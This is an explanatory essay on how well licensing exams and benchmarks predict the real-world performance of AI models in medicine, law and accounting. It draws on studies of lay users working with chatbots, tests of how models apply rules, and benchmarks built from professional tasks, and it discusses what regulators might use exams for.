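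Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They report that leading models scored 84 to 90 percent on benchmarks resembling licensing exams but 45 to 69 percent on those resembling clinical work. They call exam scores misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

The two ranges are not on a common scale, though. One benchmark may be harder than the other, and doctors' scores might fall just as far between them. The review's comparison of how models get their information is more informative. Diagnostic accuracy was 82 percent when models read a written case and 62.7 percent when they had to reach the diagnosis by talking with a patient.

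### When the public uses the model

An exam question gives the candidate all the relevant facts of the case, but a member of the public with a headache has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of this difference, with 1,298 adults in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant had to choose an action and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

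Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition (1.76 times) and chose the right action about equally often.

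Participants therefore failed to benefit from most of the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, they left out important details. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, they often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

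The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' accuracy on them was largely unrelated to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while participants using it scored below 20 percent. Simulated patients, played by a second AI model, were also a poor substitute for the participants because they did better than real people and their results varied less.

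The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and current models are much stronger. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more or less carefully. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports more favourable results from a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared a plain chatbot with two AI agents designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, and users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Since the comparison group also had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people did better with AI than without it.

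Tests of practical skill can also mislead, because a realistic subject is not enough to make a test predict real use. In early 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* led to headlines that OpenAI's health service underestimated 52 percent of emergencies. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenAI objected that the researchers had required a multiple-choice answer after a single message, so the model couldn't ask follow-up questions. About 85 percent of the underestimates came from one scenario. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested six leading models on the original prompts. It found that they chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8 percent of the time and that the errors changed with the format.

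Having trained users doesn't automatically solve the problem. Kucharski describes an AI system that advised staff in Kenyan clinics during almost 1,500 patient visits. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99 percent of the time, but the staff ignored just over 60 percent of its suggested changes to their notes. When they acted on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a helpful one.

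### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model can also fail without any user involved, by knowing a rule and applying it wrongly. For example, it may correctly state a drug's normal dose on a pharmacist's exam and still recommend that dose for a patient with kidney failure, for whom a different rule applies. An ordinary exam score combines knowledge of rules with knowledge of when they apply.

KLEAR, the November 2026 study of Korean exam questions, separates them. Kim and colleagues took 30 questions that stated how the relevant knowledge applied to the case and made two harder kinds of question from each. In one kind, the model has to judge whether the case meets the condition of a single rule. In the other, it has to decide which of several competing rules governs the case. The underlying knowledge stays the same, so a drop in accuracy should come from applying it. These are the results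 for six of the eight models:

| Model | One rule, condition to judge | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |
| K-EXAONE | 46.7% | 40.0% |

Among three Korean models, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3 percent of errors on the original questions, 60.0 percent on the middle level, and 76.9 percent on questions with competing rules. Missing or wrong knowledge fell from 41.8 to 14.3 percent of errors.

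Kim and colleagues then supplied the relevant facts with each question. Models still scored only 62.7 to 94.3 percent on the full set of 209 questions with competing rules, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the only problem. Explaining how the rules related to each other raised the scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 points.

The best model shows no such weakness, but GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, which may be easier for a newer OpenAI model than for other models. There are also only 30 groups of questions, so a single group can change the score by 3.3 points. The study had no human test-takers, so it can't show whether newly licensed professionals would handle competing rules better than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

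The method is the useful part for an evaluator. An evaluator who finds that a model fails because it lacks a fact can give it the relevant law or guideline. This is less likely to help a model that already has the right rule but applies the wrong one.

### Tests built from professional work

Another approach is to test the model on professional work instead of an exam. OpenAI's GDPval comes closest to a human baseline for whole tasks. As *ShellBench* (2026) describes it, professionals in 44 occupations did the same tasks as the model, and experts chose between the two versions without knowing which was which. However, GDPval has few tasks for any one profession. According to *APEX-Accounting* (2026), only five of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released are for accountants and auditors, so each task accounts for 20 percentage points of a model's score in that field.

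In most other tests, professionals write the tasks but don't take them. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks that professionals estimated would take one to two hours each. The time estimates are helpful, but they don't measure how many lawyers would get a task right.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test with more than 250 experts. The experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks, and the researchers turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. A model gets the input files and a computer with the necessary software, and a program then checks the model's output against the expert's result. One legal task is to calculate fees from a billing register under a particular jurisdiction's rules.

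In June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, completed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. It completed 38.1 percent of the easiest group and none of the hardest. By late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 percent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4 percent each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6 percent. Version 1.1 uses a different set of 122 tasks, so the rise from 24.0 to 45.9 percent may not be due to progress alone.

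Sun and colleagues show that the tasks in Agents' Last Exam are hard for AI, but they report no human scores and set no pass mark based on people. We therefore don't know how hard the tasks are for the people whose jobs they imitate. The expert behind each project presumably completed it correctly, with days to work on it, but another expert might take a different approach and fail the automatic check. A score of 45.9 percent on the accounting tasks would be impressive if accountants given the same five-hour limit as the models completed 50 percent, but not if they completed 95 percent.

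Professional work also has to be consistently right. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 45 audit tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 69.17 percent of its attempts, but it did so in all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44 percent).

If every attempt at every task had the same 69 percent chance of success, the model would succeed eight times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. It must therefore be very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. An audit firm could use the model for the tasks it does reliably if the firm knew in advance which ones those were.

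In 2026, Digits, a company that sells AI accounting software, compared working accountants with several general-purpose models and its own system. Each classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and an independent panel of accountants supplied the correct answers. Five general-purpose models beat the human baseline, the first time any had done so in the company's yearly tests. Digits reports that its own system scored 97.8 percent, 17 points more than the best general-purpose model's score, or about 81 percent.

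The company has more reason to exaggerate its own score than to exaggerate how well competing models did against people. Classifying transactions is routine work that firms often give to junior staff, and it is a small part of what an accountancy exam tests. But a firm with a backlog of transactions would still find this result more useful than a pass in that exam.

### What exams are still good for

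The makers of OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, announced that it had achieved a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam. Kucharski asks whether, if it had done badly, people would have dismissed the exam as unrealistic or treated the result as a weakness to fix.

A fail can be more informative than a pass. Suppose 40 of 100 models are good enough for a certain job. Suppose also that 98 percent of the good ones pass the exam, because the job needs that knowledge, and so do 70 percent of the others:

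| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40 models that are good enough | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 models that are not | 42 | 18 |
| Share that are good enough | 48% | 4% |

Before the exam, each of these models had a 40 percent chance of being good enough. Passing raises that chance only to 48 percent, while failing lowers it to 4 percent. Before treating a fail as evidence about the model, the evaluator has to rule out a technical cause, such as a scoring program that couldn't find the answers.

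Professional work also depends on the knowledge that exams test. If a model hasn't learned that two drugs interact, it can warn a doctor only by looking the interaction up, and it may miss the need to check. Sun and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Agents' Last Exam and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute the failures more to a lack of specialist knowledge than to an inability to carry out the steps. Exams for the relevant profession might have revealed some of those gaps, although many of the tasks require knowledge of particular software, which few exams cover.

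Exams are also quick and inexpensive to run. Running GPT-5.5 on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam in June cost about $570 and took about 390 hours of computing time, whereas PadhAI answered a 100-question civil-service paper in under seven minutes. A developer can therefore give an exam to every new version of a model and notice quickly if a change has damaged its medical knowledge. Exams are useful for this even when a model already scores near the maximum, because its score can still fall.

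### Exams as evidence for regulators

Hong and colleagues suggested that a legal assistant should first meet the standard for human professionals. This is sensible as a minimum requirement. Gong and colleagues note that regulators want consistent, validated measures. They also report that none of the 1,016 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 2024 used a large language model, so high exam scores alone had not led to authorisation for such systems.

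A regulator that copied the whole system for licensing doctors, not only its exam, would also require a model that passed to complete something like a residency, working on real cases while professionals checked its output and recorded its errors. Gong and colleagues ask for practice-based testing and human oversight, and Bean and colleagues want tests with real users before a health system offers a model to the public. Tests with real users are more important for a model that advises patients directly, since participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did badly with models that could answer correctly on their own.

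A licence for AI would also have to apply to one version of a model, with its instructions and tools, because companies update their models without notice. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test. Exams would be useful for retesting because they are quick to repeat, whereas a model might be out of date before the slower supervised trial finished.
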